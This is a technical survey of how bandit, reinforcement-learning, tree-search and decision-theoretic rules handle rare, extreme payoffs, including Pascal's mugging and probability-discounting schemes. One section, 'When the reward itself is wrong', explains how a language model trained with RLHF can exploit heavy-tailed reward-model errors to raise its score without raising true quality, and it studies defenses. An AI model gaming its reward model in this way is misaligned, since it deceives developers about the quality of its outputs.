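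Several researchers have tried to avoid using v. According to *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024), Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues did so in 2017 for payoffs with finite variance, by combining a robust estimator with random exploration. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (2021) doesn't require any finite moment, but it assumes that payoffs are symmetric around their center. B doesn't meet that assumption, because symmetry around 1,000 would require it to pay 2,000 as often as it pays 0. No method can use the evidence to tell B from D before B's first jackpot, so removing v from the formula only moves the decision about rare outcomes to another part of the algorithm.

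### Choices that lead to other choices

In a Markov decision process, each action yields a reward and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) adapts two standard learning algorithms to Markov decision processes with heavy-tailed rewards.

Their Heavy-UCRL2 keeps a range of plausible values for every reward and every transition probability, using a robust estimator for the rewards. It finds the most favorable model within those ranges, follows the best policy for that model until it has doubled its number of trials of some action in some state, and then plans again. With S states, A actions and T steps, its regret is of order

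D S√(AT) + (SAT)^(1/(1+ε))

up to logarithms. D is the expected time to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. The first term comes from learning the transitions and the second from learning the rewards. Theorists usually treat rewards as known, because with bounded rewards the transitions are harder to learn. Heavy tails reverse this. At ε = 0.1 and T = 10⁶, the second term's factor of T is about 285,000, while √T is 1,000. Zhuang and Sui prove that the regret must grow at least as fast as T^(1/(1+ε)).

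Their other algorithm, Heavy-Q-Learning, keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value. It replaces any reward beyond a threshold with 0 and adds a bonus to compensate. The threshold rises with the number of visits and with u, an upper limit on the average of |X|^(1+ε). For B, with ε = 1, u = 10¹² and a logarithmic factor of 20, the algorithm replaces every jackpot in the first 20 million visits with 0. With u = 1, it would do this for the first 2 × 10¹⁹ visits.

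Zhuang and Sui tested both robust algorithms on two small artificial environments and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. The rewards came from a symmetric distribution with infinite variance (an α-stable distribution with α = 1.1). Ordinary Q-learning and posterior sampling, a Bayesian method, collected more reward at first but settled on worse policies. The robust algorithms kept exploring and ended well ahead.

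A third experiment tested Heavy-DQN, a neural-network version, on MountainCar, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Zhuang and Sui added noise of the same kind, with a scale of 5, to the usual rewards and ran 24 seeds. Heavy-DQN got close to the best policy, while networks with unclipped rewards, or with rewards clipped to the range from −5 to 5, got stuck on worse policies.

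These are good results for noisy rewards, but the noise was symmetric, so the extreme rewards gave almost no information about which action was better. Cutting them off removed noise and added very little bias. None of the three experiments included an action like B, whose value comes entirely from its extreme reward.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that works both when losses come from fixed distributions and when an adversary can change them from one episode to the next, without the user having to specify which case applies. If the average of |loss|^α is bounded, with α between 1 and 2, the regret grows only like log T in the first case and like T^(1/α) in the second. The algorithm requires α and the bound as inputs.

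That result holds when the transition probabilities are known. If the agent has to learn them, the regret in a stable environment grows like (log T)², and Chen and colleagues need a further condition called truncative nonnegativity. It allows negative losses, which are gains, but requires a truncated average of the losses to stay at or above zero. B fails this condition because its only large outcome is a gain.

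### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search can misjudge the uncertainty in its estimates even when every payoff is bounded. Its best-known version, UCT, treats each point in the tree as a separate choice among actions and adds a bonus proportional to √((log t)/s) to each action's estimated value. That bonus is suitable if large errors are exponentially rare, but payoffs high in the tree depend on the search's choices lower down, so they are neither independent nor drawn from a fixed distribution. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that the original proof for UCT failed to account for this. They prove convergence for a larger bonus, proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2). AlphaGo Zero's bonus, t^(1/2)/s, is closer to theirs than to the logarithmic one.

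The proof's error bounds weaken quickly at each level up the tree. If the chance that an average over n visits is off by more than z/√n is at most a constant times z^(−ξ) at one level, the exponent one level higher is only ξ/4 − 1. An exponent of 2 at the top therefore requires 12 one level down, 52 at the next and 212 at the one below that. The argument works for bounded payoffs at the bottom of the tree because they satisfy the bound for any exponent.

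If the payoffs have only a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality gives an exponent of 2, which becomes −1/2 after one level, so the proof no longer guarantees anything.

Robust estimates at the bottom of the tree might help. A median of k block averages is far off only if about half of those averages are, which gives an exponent of about k. But the planner would still need a new proof for the higher levels, because the mean there shifts as the search below improves, and even the estimators that tolerate dependent rollouts assume a fixed mean.

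Storage is another obstacle, because a robust estimate usually takes more memory than a single running average. According to Bubeck and colleagues, a truncated mean takes a fixed amount of memory, median-of-means takes an amount proportional to log(1/δ), and Catoni's estimator has to store every payoff. Trinh and colleagues store a whole distribution for each action, though they do it to measure risk.

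Other researchers have changed the stored average in ways that don't protect against rare payoffs. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) replaces it with a power mean, which lies between the average and the maximum. This gives high values more influence, the opposite of trimming. Suppose 99% of the visits to a point went to an action worth 1, and 1% to an action whose average is 100,000 because of one jackpot. The ordinary average is about 1,000, while the power mean with exponent 2 is 10,000. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends the approach to continuous problems with random transitions.

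*Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) includes the variance of the sampled payoffs in the bonus, so the planner doesn't have to supply it. But after 10,000 payoffs of 0 from B, the sample variance is 0 and that part of the bonus disappears. The planner then has much the same problem as the one that assumed v = 1.

### Fitted value functions

A planner that cannot visit every state has to fit a function that predicts values from features of the state and action. In the simplest case, the function is linear with d coefficients. Fitting it by ordinary least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors, so one extreme payoff can distort every prediction.

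Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, handle noise whose variance is infinite. They start with a rough fit that minimizes absolute errors. Then they use part of the data to set a cutoff, replace any larger prediction error in another part with 0, and fit a correction to what remains. They repeat this about log n times, with fresh data each time. The final error is of order

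ν^(1/α) × ((d + log(1/δ))/n)^((α−1)/α)

where ν bounds the average of |noise|^α. No method can improve on this order, and the planner doesn't need to know α or ν. At α = 1.5 and d = 100, the method needs roughly a tenth of the data that estimating each coefficient separately would need, ignoring constants and the log(1/δ) term.

The guarantee applies only above a minimum sample size, and it requires that the features have finite fourth moments and that the true values are linear in the features. If the values aren't linear, choosing the option with the highest predicted value can go badly wrong even without sampling error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with one adjustable setting, unlimited data and a misspecified model that is accurate on average. The setting with the highest predicted payoff has a true payoff of zero, and the predicted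 payoff can be arbitrarily large. The model's errors are small across the old data but large at the setting the planner chooses.

### When the reward itself is wrong

The same thing can happen if the planner measures its reward perfectly but the reward is a flawed stand-in for what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgments and then train a language model to score highly on it. The score is the true value of a response plus an error. To stop the language model from exploiting the errors, developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses is from the original model's.

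Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, which they define as having a tail that thins out more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the original model's responses score above x with probability x⁻³, and a new model copies it but raises the chance of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁴. The average score rises by at least 100, while the KL divergence is only about 0.003. If the new model instead raises the chance of a score above a billion to 10⁻⁷, the average still rises by at least 100, but the divergence is only about 0.000005. In the limit, the average score can be arbitrarily high while the true value is no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

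If the errors and the true value are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value achieved grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

Better estimation can't repair a heavy-tailed reward error, because the new model's average score really is high. With 10,000 responses, a trimmed mean would discard the one or so that scored above a million. But with ten million responses, about a thousand would score that high, and a trimmed mean that removes 16 responses from each end would keep nearly all of them. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward function would prevent the problem, but using one means giving the planner a different reward to maximize.

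Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores of 16,000 ordinary chatbot responses looked roughly normal, while those of 30,000 random token strings were light-tailed for one model and ambiguous for the other. They then searched directly for high-scoring strings and found that using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but samples of this size can't rule out rarer extremes. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future rewards may have heavier tails.

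Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 23 for a threshold of a million and 30 for a threshold of a billion, so the penalty grows as the trick becomes more extreme. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. In their experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, the Rényi penalty kept the scores closer to the true reward than the KL penalty did.

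Tails also matter when developers don't retrain the model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens as N grows if the true value is bounded and the errors are independent of it. With normal errors, the chosen response approaches the best possible one. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the quality levels off. With heavier tails, it eventually falls back to that of a random response, because an extreme score is then almost entirely error.

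Their simulations agree. The main set of 54 used N up to 512 and errors from several Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails when they have fewer degrees of freedom. With 6 degrees of freedom or fewer, quality always peaked and then declined. With 30, it was still rising at N = 512, although the theory predicts that it must eventually fall.

In real data the declines were rare. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, and every clear failure was in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answers, with accuracy peaking at N = 4 and about 6 percentage points lower at N = 256.

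Best-of-N picks the response with the highest score, so passing every score through a function like Catoni's ψ, which compresses large values but keeps their order, would not change the choice. Gui and colleagues instead check the true quality of the top-ranked responses in one half of the data, set a limit on N, and test that limit on the other half. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the tail from the scores alone and uses it to set how strongly to favor the top-scoring responses.

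Gui and colleagues also prove that a defect in only the top share q of the scores has little effect until N is around 1/q. A pool of 32 responses is therefore almost useless for detecting a flaw in the top thousandth, but a planner that searches through thousands of candidates would reach that flaw.

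## Turning an estimator into a decision rule

In the evaluation problem, the planner knows the probability of every payoff and must score each distribution. It can replace the mean with a robust estimator's formula, applied to the distribution with probabilities in place of sample proportions. Statisticians call any rule that turns a distribution into one number a functional.

Action A has a sure payoff of 1, and all the rules below give it a score of 1. Action B has a payoff of 10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶ and 0 otherwise, so its mean payoff is 1,000. The rules differ in how they score B.

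### Medians and other quantiles

Demski's *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* ranks actions by their median utility, which is 0 for both B and action C, where C loses 10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶. A median planner therefore treats B and C alike, just as it would if it had seen only zeros from both, even though it now has their exact distributions. It would choose C over a certain loss of 1.

The median depends only on the order of the outcomes, so the planner doesn't need to know how much better one is than another. This is convenient but dangerous. An action that yields 2 with probability 51% and −10⁹ with probability 49% has a median of 2, so a planner that maximizes the median would choose it over A.

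Armstrong defends the median in *Median utility rather than mean?* partly on the grounds that it can't be very far from the mean. The gap is at most the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of a payoff from the mean. For B, that limit is about 2,000 and the actual gap is 1,000. The limit is too loose to prevent a planner that uses the median from ignoring B's entire expected value.

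The median is one of a family of rules that Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derives from axioms about preferences. The planner picks a number τ between 0 and 1 and scores each action by its τ-quantile, the smallest value v such that the payoff is at most v with probability at least τ. A lower τ means more aversion to bad outcomes. The planner considers only the worst case at τ = 0 and only the best case at τ = 1. B's score is 0 for every τ up to 0.999999 and 10⁹ for every τ above that, so no quantile is close to B's expected value of 1,000.

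Rostek cites a theorem by Christopher Chambers that quantiles are essentially the only rules that use just the order of outcomes and never rank an action below one with worse odds at every level. But Rostek advises against using quantiles where the spread of outcomes matters, as it does for B and C.

As a compromise, Armstrong (2015) suggests in *Mean of quantiles* averaging the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile. More generally, the planner can divide the distribution into n equally likely parts and average the n − 1 values at the boundaries. B scores 0 for any n up to a million. At n = 1,000,001 the highest boundary reaches the jackpot and the score jumps to 1,000. The score then falls to about 500 before the second-highest boundary reaches the jackpot too, and the swings get smaller as n grows. A commenter on the post proved that the score converges to the mean, if the mean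 exists. Armstrong notes that for large enough n this planner pays Pascal's mugger.

Another commenter asked what the compromise was supposed to optimize and how to tell a good compromise from a bad one. The same questions apply to most of the rules below, which have a setting that moves them from something like the median to the mean.

### Cutting off the tails

The oldest proposal is to treat outcomes with very small probabilities as impossible. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, gives a counterexample in which a lottery pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 to some large N. The lottery is obviously worth playing, but if N is large enough, every prize is so improbable that the rule ignores it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, raise a related problem. The rule counts a 50% chance of ten more happy years if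 it is described as a single outcome, but ignores it if it is described as a great many slightly different lives, each very unlikely.

Pruss therefore proposes a version of the Winsorized mean. For a small threshold ε, the upper cutoff T is the smallest value that utility exceeds with probability at most ε/2. The lower cutoff t is the largest value that utility falls below with probability at most ε/2. The planner replaces any utility above T with T and any below t with t, then takes the expected value. In the lottery, the changes at the two ends cancel, so the score equals the mean. If ε/2 is 1/1,024, the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2ⁿ in utility scores 11.

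B's Winsorized score is 0 if ε/2 is at least one in a million, and 1,000 if it is any smaller.

Kosonen describes a similar rule, stochastic discounting, which replaces only utilities far from zero and treats gains and losses separately. An agent's choice can therefore depend on where zero is set. Suppose the threshold is 2%, and the agent can choose between a sure $1 and a gamble that loses $1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise wins $10. If the agent measures changes from its current wealth, it ignores the loss, values the gamble at $9.90, and takes it. If it instead measures total wealth and already has $2,000, the loss would leave it with $1,000. The gamble is certain to leave it with at least that much, so the rule discounts nothing. The agent then values the gamble at $1,999.90 and takes the safe option, which is worth $2,001. Pruss's rule avoids this problem because adding the same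 amount to every outcome also moves the cutoffs by that amount.

Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas formulate and Kosonen develops further, corresponds to the trimmed mean. It removes a probability of ε from each end of the distribution and takes the expected value of the rest. If an outcome straddles a cutoff, the planner removes only part of its probability. For B, removing half a millionth from each end leaves half of the jackpot's probability, so the score is 500, whereas Pruss's rule gives 1,000 with the same cutoffs. Removing a millionth or more from each end gives a score of 0.

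A planner can still use the removed tails to break ties. Beckstead and Thomas compare tied options by their expected value given an extreme outcome, and Kosonen compares them by ordinary expected utility. Under either rule, a planner that ignores the top thousandth chooses B over nothing but won't give up even the smallest sure gain for it.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) applies the same methods to agents that are unsure which moral theory is right. In one example, a firefighting robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory and 1% in a theory of absolute duties. The utilitarian theory rates entering the left room at −1 and the right room at −2, while the other theory rates them at −10,000 and −1,000. The weighted averages are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes right because of a theory in which it has only 1% credence. The weighted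 medians are −1 and −2, so a median rule sends it left. The paper also defines a weighted trimmed mean and proves that both alternatives avoid the most extreme form of this problem and that the median avoids it altogether.

### Medians of averages and balance points

Median-of-means also has a counterpart for known distributions, which scores an action by the median of the average payoff over m independent draws. With m = 1 this is the ordinary median, and as m grows it approaches the mean. B scores 0 until m reaches 693,147, when the chance of at least one jackpot passes one half. The score then jumps to about 1,443, well above B's mean. As m grows further, the score falls to about 600, then jumps to about 1,190 when two or more jackpots become more likely than not.

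Catoni's estimator is the most direct to turn into a decision rule. The score is the number y at which the average of ψ((X − y)/s) is zero, where X is the payoff, s is a scale and ψ is an influence function. Catoni's ψ grows like a logarithm. Peter Huber's older choice of ψ(x) equals x between −1 and 1, −1 below that range and 1 above it. With Huber's function, the planner in effect moves any payoff more than s away from the score to a distance of exactly s, and y is the mean of the adjusted payoffs. This is also a kind of Winsorizing, but with cutoffs at a fixed distance from the score instead of at a fixed probability.

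The table shows how B fares under each rule, and what it takes for B to beat A.

| Rule | Score of B at one setting | B beats A if |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 0 at τ = 0.5 | τ is above 0.999999 |
| Mean of quantiles | 0 with 4 parts | there are more than a million parts |
| Winsorized expected utility | 0 with 0.1% at each end | the share at each end is below 10⁻⁶ |
| Tail discounting | 0 with 0.1% at each end | the share at each end is below about 10⁻⁶ |
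| Median of averages | 0 with 10,000 draws | there are at least 693,147 draws |
| Huber balance point | 0.001 with s = 1,000 | s is above about a million |
| Catoni balance point | 0.027 with s = 1,000 | s is above about 53,000 |

All seven rules reject B at the settings in the middle column, but they differ as the jackpot grows. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if, for any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning it better than the sure payoff. Others call this fanaticism. If utility has no upper limit, expected value is reckless, and so is Catoni's balance point, because a logarithm has no upper limit either.

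For a prize with probability p to outweigh a fixed sure payoff, its logarithm must grow in proportion to 1/p, so the prize must be of order e^(c/p) for some constant c. With s = 1 and a probability of one in a million, the prize must be about 10^198,970 to beat A. No ordinary source of value comes near that, but a mugger can easily name a far larger number, such as 3↑↑4, a tower of four threes. Yudkowsky's original mugger would therefore still win if the planner's credence shrank only with the length of the threat's description.

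The St. Petersburg game follows the same pattern. With s = 1, Catoni's balance point for prizes of 2ⁿ is about 4.4. If the prizes are e^(2ⁿ), no balance point exists.

Huber's function has a ceiling, which limits the effect of a prize of any size. If an action otherwise pays 0, a prize with probability p below one half can raise its score to at most ps/(1 − p). With s = 1,000, B would score 0.001 even if its jackpot were 3↑↑↑↑3. Recommending Catoni's estimator as protection against Pascal's mugging seems a mistake, because its logarithm has no ceiling and suits data with finite variance, which a mugger's offers need not have.

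### Two families of rules

Economists had studied most of these functionals, or close relatives, before anyone proposed them as an answer to Pascal's mugging. The quantile and trimming rules are extreme members of the rank-dependent family, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes as well as its probability. The best-known version in philosophy is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas give its formula as the sum over all outcomes x of

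[r(P(at least as good as x)) − r(P(better than x))] × u(x)

Here r is a function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. For the median, r jumps from 0 to 1 at one half. For a mean of quantiles, r rises in steps. For tail discounting, leaving tie-breaking aside, r is 0 up to ε, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 1 − ε and stays there. Pruss's r is also flat at both ends, but it equals p in between, so it jumps at each cutoff.

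Without its flat ends, r would not stop the mugger, even if it were quite averse to risk. Suppose r(p) = p². B then scores 10⁻¹² × 10⁹ = 0.001, and A wins. But if the jackpot rises to 10¹³, B scores 10. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a risk function that gives every positive probability some weight is still reckless when utility is unbounded. Buchak's theory requires r to keep rising, so they fit tail discounting into it by giving the ends an infinitesimal slope, just enough to break ties.

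The balance-point rules belong to a different family. They satisfy betweenness, a weaker requirement than the Independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under the definition in Dekel (1986), *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, a planner that prefers gamble P to gamble Q must rank any random mixture of the two between them. If it is indifferent between P and Q, it must also be indifferent between each of them and any mixture. Chew and Epstein (1989) describe betweenness as one of two axiomatic approaches that weaken expected utility while keeping preferences transitive.

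It is easy to see why a balance point has this property. For a fixed y, the average of ψ((X − y)/s) under a mixture is the weighted average of its values under P and Q. If P and Q both balance at y, so does every mixture. If P balances at a higher number than Q, the mixture's average is positive at Q's balance point and negative at P's, so the mixture balances somewhere between the two. (With a ceiling on ψ, there are some ties to sort out.)

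Tail discounting can violate betweenness badly. Suppose a planner trims 1% of the probability from each tail and averages the rest. It can choose a sure 10 or a gamble that pays 112 with probability 90% and loses 1,000 with probability 10%. The gamble scores about 9.9. If the planner instead tosses a biased coin that gives it the gamble 10% of the time and the sure 10 otherwise, the chance of losing 1,000 falls to exactly 1%. The planner ignores that loss, and the mixture scores about 18. It therefore prefers the coin toss to either option, even though it values neither at more than 10.

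Dekel also proves a converse, that any preferences satisfying betweenness and some standard conditions can be represented by an equation in which the utility of an outcome depends on the overall value of the gamble that contains it. When the outcomes are numbers in a limited range, the sure amount that is as good as a gamble solves an equation of the same form as Catoni's. The sets of equally good gambles are flat, as under expected utility, but need not be parallel. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) places weighted expected utility and disappointment aversion, two well-known economic models, in the same family.

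So a Huber planner is like an expected-utility maximizer whose utility stops rising at a distance s above the value of the gamble it is considering, which means the ceiling moves from one gamble to the next. Dekel assumes that there is a best and a worst outcome, which a planner with unbounded utility doesn't have. Balance points satisfy betweenness even without that assumption, as long as they exist.

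The median belongs to both families, apart from ties. It is the balance point y for an influence function that counts every payoff above y as 1 and every payoff below y as −1.

### The statistical cutoff vanishes

Pruss calls ε "mysterious", and it would help a lot if statistics could supply its value. Statisticians do have a principled rule for how much of a sample to trim, which is to remove a share of about log(1/δ)/n from each end. For δ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 rollouts, that is about 0.14%.

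But the trimmed share depends on n. With a billion rollouts, it is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, far below the probability of B's jackpot. The planner would expect about a thousand jackpots, and the trimmed mean would delete only about 14 of them, for a score of about 986. The blocks in median-of-means also get longer as the sample grows, and Catoni's scale increases with √n. All these estimators approach the ordinary mean because their settings guard against errors that no longer occur in a large sample.

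A planner that knows the distribution has no sample size n. If anything, it is like a planner with unlimited rollouts, for which the right amount to trim is zero. If it trims 0.1% from each end anyway, it acts as if it had seen the action tried only about 14,000 times, at δ = 10⁻⁶. A commenter on *Mean of quantiles* explained how statisticians measure the efficiency of estimators, but doubted that this was relevant because Armstrong was starting from a known distribution.

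There are two problems with using the amount of evidence behind a planner's credences as n, even though no real planner simply knows a distribution. If the planner reached its credences by Bayes' rule, they already account for how little it has seen, so trimming would count the same uncertainty twice. Each action would also get its own threshold, depending on how well the planner understood it, and gambles with exactly known odds, such as the St. Petersburg game, would not be trimmed at all.

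The statistical theory therefore doesn't support a fixed ε, and other reasons for choosing one have led to very different numbers. Kosonen reports that the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, because reasonable people ignore it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row. The largest and smallest of these thresholds differ by a factor of about 200 billion. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore B's jackpot, while Monton would take B. All three would refuse Bostrom's mugger, whose credibility is 1 in 10 quadrillion.

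Monton regards the threshold as subjective. Kosonen finds this reasonable for a person's own preferences but less reasonable in ethics, where the question is which option is actually better.

### Events not expected in a lifetime

Kaj Sotala's post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive a threshold from the long-run argument for expected value, which depends on the agent being able to repeat similar bets often enough for the average payoff to approach the mean. Suppose an agent could take a deal every second for 60 years, each with a 10⁻²¹ chance of yielding 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. The chance that none of these deals, about 1.9 billion in total, pays off is 0.999999999998. Sotala first suggests ignoring any outcome that the agent expects to happen less than once in a lifetime of such deals.

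In the post's example, an agent has 1,000 units of time. One action takes one unit, has an expected utility of 2 and succeeds a third of the time. Repeating it for all 1,000 units gives a total expected utility of 2,000. A second action takes five units, has an expected utility of 20 and succeeds once in a hundred tries. The agent has time for 200 tries and can expect two successes, so it counts this action's expected utility in full, for a total of 4,000. A third action has an astronomical expected utility, but its probability of success is 10⁻¹⁴, so the agent counts it as worthless.

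This gives the threshold a meaning that the statistical cutoff lacks, because the agent's lifetime limits how many bets it can make. It is also close to scoring actions by the median of an average of m draws, where m is the number of bets in a lifetime. The median rule starts to count a jackpot when the expected number of payoffs reaches about 0.69 instead of 1.

Sotala concedes that a threshold of one expected event is probably too high, because an agent using it would not wear a seat belt. The post allows more cautious agents a lower threshold but offers no objective way to choose it. A commenter replied that lowering the threshold until the results look right only defines the mugging away.

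The same commenter pointed out that the results depend on how one groups events. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. Each risk is negligible on its own, but the chance of getting at least one disease is about 63%. Tail discounting handles this case better because it orders whole outcomes from worst to best and adds up their probabilities before discounting any of them.

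Sharp cutoffs also cause problems. For someone who lives 80 years, a near-infinite disaster that happens once every 80.01 years would count for nothing, while one that happens every 79.99 years would dominate the person's decisions. Another commenter considered phasing the weight in gradually, between 0.01 and 1 expected events over a lifetime, but realized that this only moves the jump to about once in 8,000 years, because even a tiny weight is decisive when the stakes are high enough. He concluded that bounded utility was probably the real remedy.

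Another weakness of the lifetime threshold is that it protects AI planners less the more decisions they make. A planner that chose B once per second for 60 years would get about 1,900 jackpots on average, so the rule counts B in full. The threshold is even lower for a planner that decides faster or counts the decisions of all its copies.

### The chance of malfunction

In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan sets the threshold at the probability of the agent's own malfunction, and the agent should disregard any hypothesis less probable than that. Any physical machine has some chance of a serious fault in its reasoning or perception, whether from broken hardware, corrupted software or deliberate deception. Razdan suggests that this chance might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less for a well-designed system, and that engineers could estimate it from component failure rates.

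Razdan argues that evidence can never make such a hypothesis credible. If the agent seems to see proof that the mugger has magic powers, a malfunction in the agent would explain the same observations and was more probable to begin with. Razdan adds that several independent agents could safely use a lower threshold than one agent, because a majority of them are much less likely to malfunction together.

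The idea is appealing because it uses a quantity that designers want to know anyway, but its claim about evidence is too strong. A malfunction could produce almost any experience, so it is unlikely to produce any particular one. Suppose a hypothesis with a prior probability of 10⁻¹² predicts a specific 20-digit number, and the agent observes that number. If a malfunction has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and would produce 20 random digits, the observation leaves the hypothesis 10¹⁸ times as probable as a malfunction. The argument is much stronger when the alternative explanation is a deceiver who knows which evidence to fake.

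An agent may still need to consider the alternative even when a malfunction is the likelier explanation. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposed a similar cutoff of one in ten billion, arguing that at least one person alive is probably completely out of touch with reality and can't tell. The reply was that we set that possibility aside because it gives no guidance about what to do, which would still be true if it were more likely. If a malfunction makes every action equally good in expectation, it doesn't affect how the actions compare, so the choice depends on the less probable hypothesis unless the planner has some other reason to ignore it.

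The threshold may also be too low. Razdan argues that it would not hide most catastrophic risks, because they are far more probable than a malfunction. The planner would therefore still consider disasters such as C, but with a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰ it would also count B's one-in-a-million jackpot in full and give up a sure 1 for it. Each improvement in the machine's reliability lowers the cutoff, so the planner counts even less probable outcomes.

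## Independence, dominance and money pumps

A planner that ignores rare outcomes no longer ranks options by expected utility, so it must violate at least one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which together imply expected utility. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives computer-checked proofs of this theorem. The axioms cover simple options and also mixtures, which are lotteries that give one option with some probability and another option otherwise.

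1. Completeness: of any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture of them is worse.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z at the same odds.

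The rules in the last section give each option a numerical score, and numbers always have an order. A planner that ranks options by these scores keeps completeness and transitivity as long as the scores exist.

Continuity is harder to satisfy. Suppose a planner Winsorizes the most extreme one-in-a-million probability at each end. Action B (10⁹ with probability 10⁻⁶, otherwise 0) then scores 0, so the planner prefers a sure 500. If the probability of 10⁹ rises by even one in a trillion, Winsorizing no longer replaces that outcome, and the score jumps to 1,000. The planner therefore prefers any mixture of B and a sure 10⁹ to the sure 500, however small the share of the sure 10⁹, which violates Continuity. It would also pay 999 for a change that adds 0.001 to B's expected value. Under tail discounting, the same change raises B's score only from 0 to 0.001, because tail discounting can remove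 part of an outcome's probability.

None of the robust rules satisfies Independence, though the balance points come closest because they satisfy betweenness. Under Huber's function with a scale of 10, a 40% chance of 100 scores about 6.7, so the planner prefers it to a sure 6. If each option is mixed half and half with a sure loss of 8, the mixture with the sure 6 scores −1 and the mixture with the gamble scores −2.5, so the preference reverses. This happens because Huber's function counts the 100 as 10 more than the option's overall score, so the 100 counts as 16.7 in the original gamble but only 7.5 in the mixture.

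### Dominance

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some state with positive probability. Preferring a dominated option is harder to defend than violating Continuity or Independence, because the agent knows the other option can't turn out worse.

Treating outcomes below a threshold probability as impossible violates dominance. In the version Kosonen calls naive discounting, the agent scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. It is then indifferent between nothing and a free ticket with a tiny chance of a million dollars. Breaking ties by ordinary expected utility fixes this case but not the next one.

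Suppose a machine draws a number from 1 to 100. A plain ticket pays $10 on numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing otherwise. An improved ticket is the same except that it pays $100 instead of $10 on number 50. With a threshold of 3%, the agent ignores the $100 prize on both tickets. The plain ticket then has a 50/99 chance of $10, worth $5.05, and the improved ticket has a 49/98 chance, worth $5. The agent prefers the plain ticket because it counts the $10 prize on number 50 but ignores the $100 prize that replaces it.

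Tail discounting avoids this by trimming the same share from every option. Trimming 3% from each end leaves both tickets with a 48% chance of $10 and a 46% chance of nothing, so they tie at an average of about $5.11 over the remaining 94%. Ordinary expected utility then breaks the tie in favor of the improved ticket. In general, improving an outcome can't lower any quantile, so it can't lower the average of the middle quantiles. If that average stays the same, the tie-breaker favors the improved option.

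Some versions of discounting ignore unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes. Kosonen shows that one version, which compares options two at a time, can rank them in a circle. With the same machine and a threshold of 2%, an agent could face three options: a long shot that pays $1,000 on numbers 1 and 2, a sure $10, and a hedge that pays $1,000 on number 1 and $1 otherwise. The long shot beats the sure $10 because its 2% chance of $1,000 just meets the threshold. The sure $10 beats the hedge, whose 1% chance of $1,000 doesn't count. But the hedge beats the long shot, because they pay the same on number 1, the agent ignores number 2, and the hedge pays $1 more on numbers 3 to 100.

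Cyclic preferences can cost an agent money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. The dean charges $20 for each switch to a preferred contract, so after three switches the professor has the original contract and $60 less.

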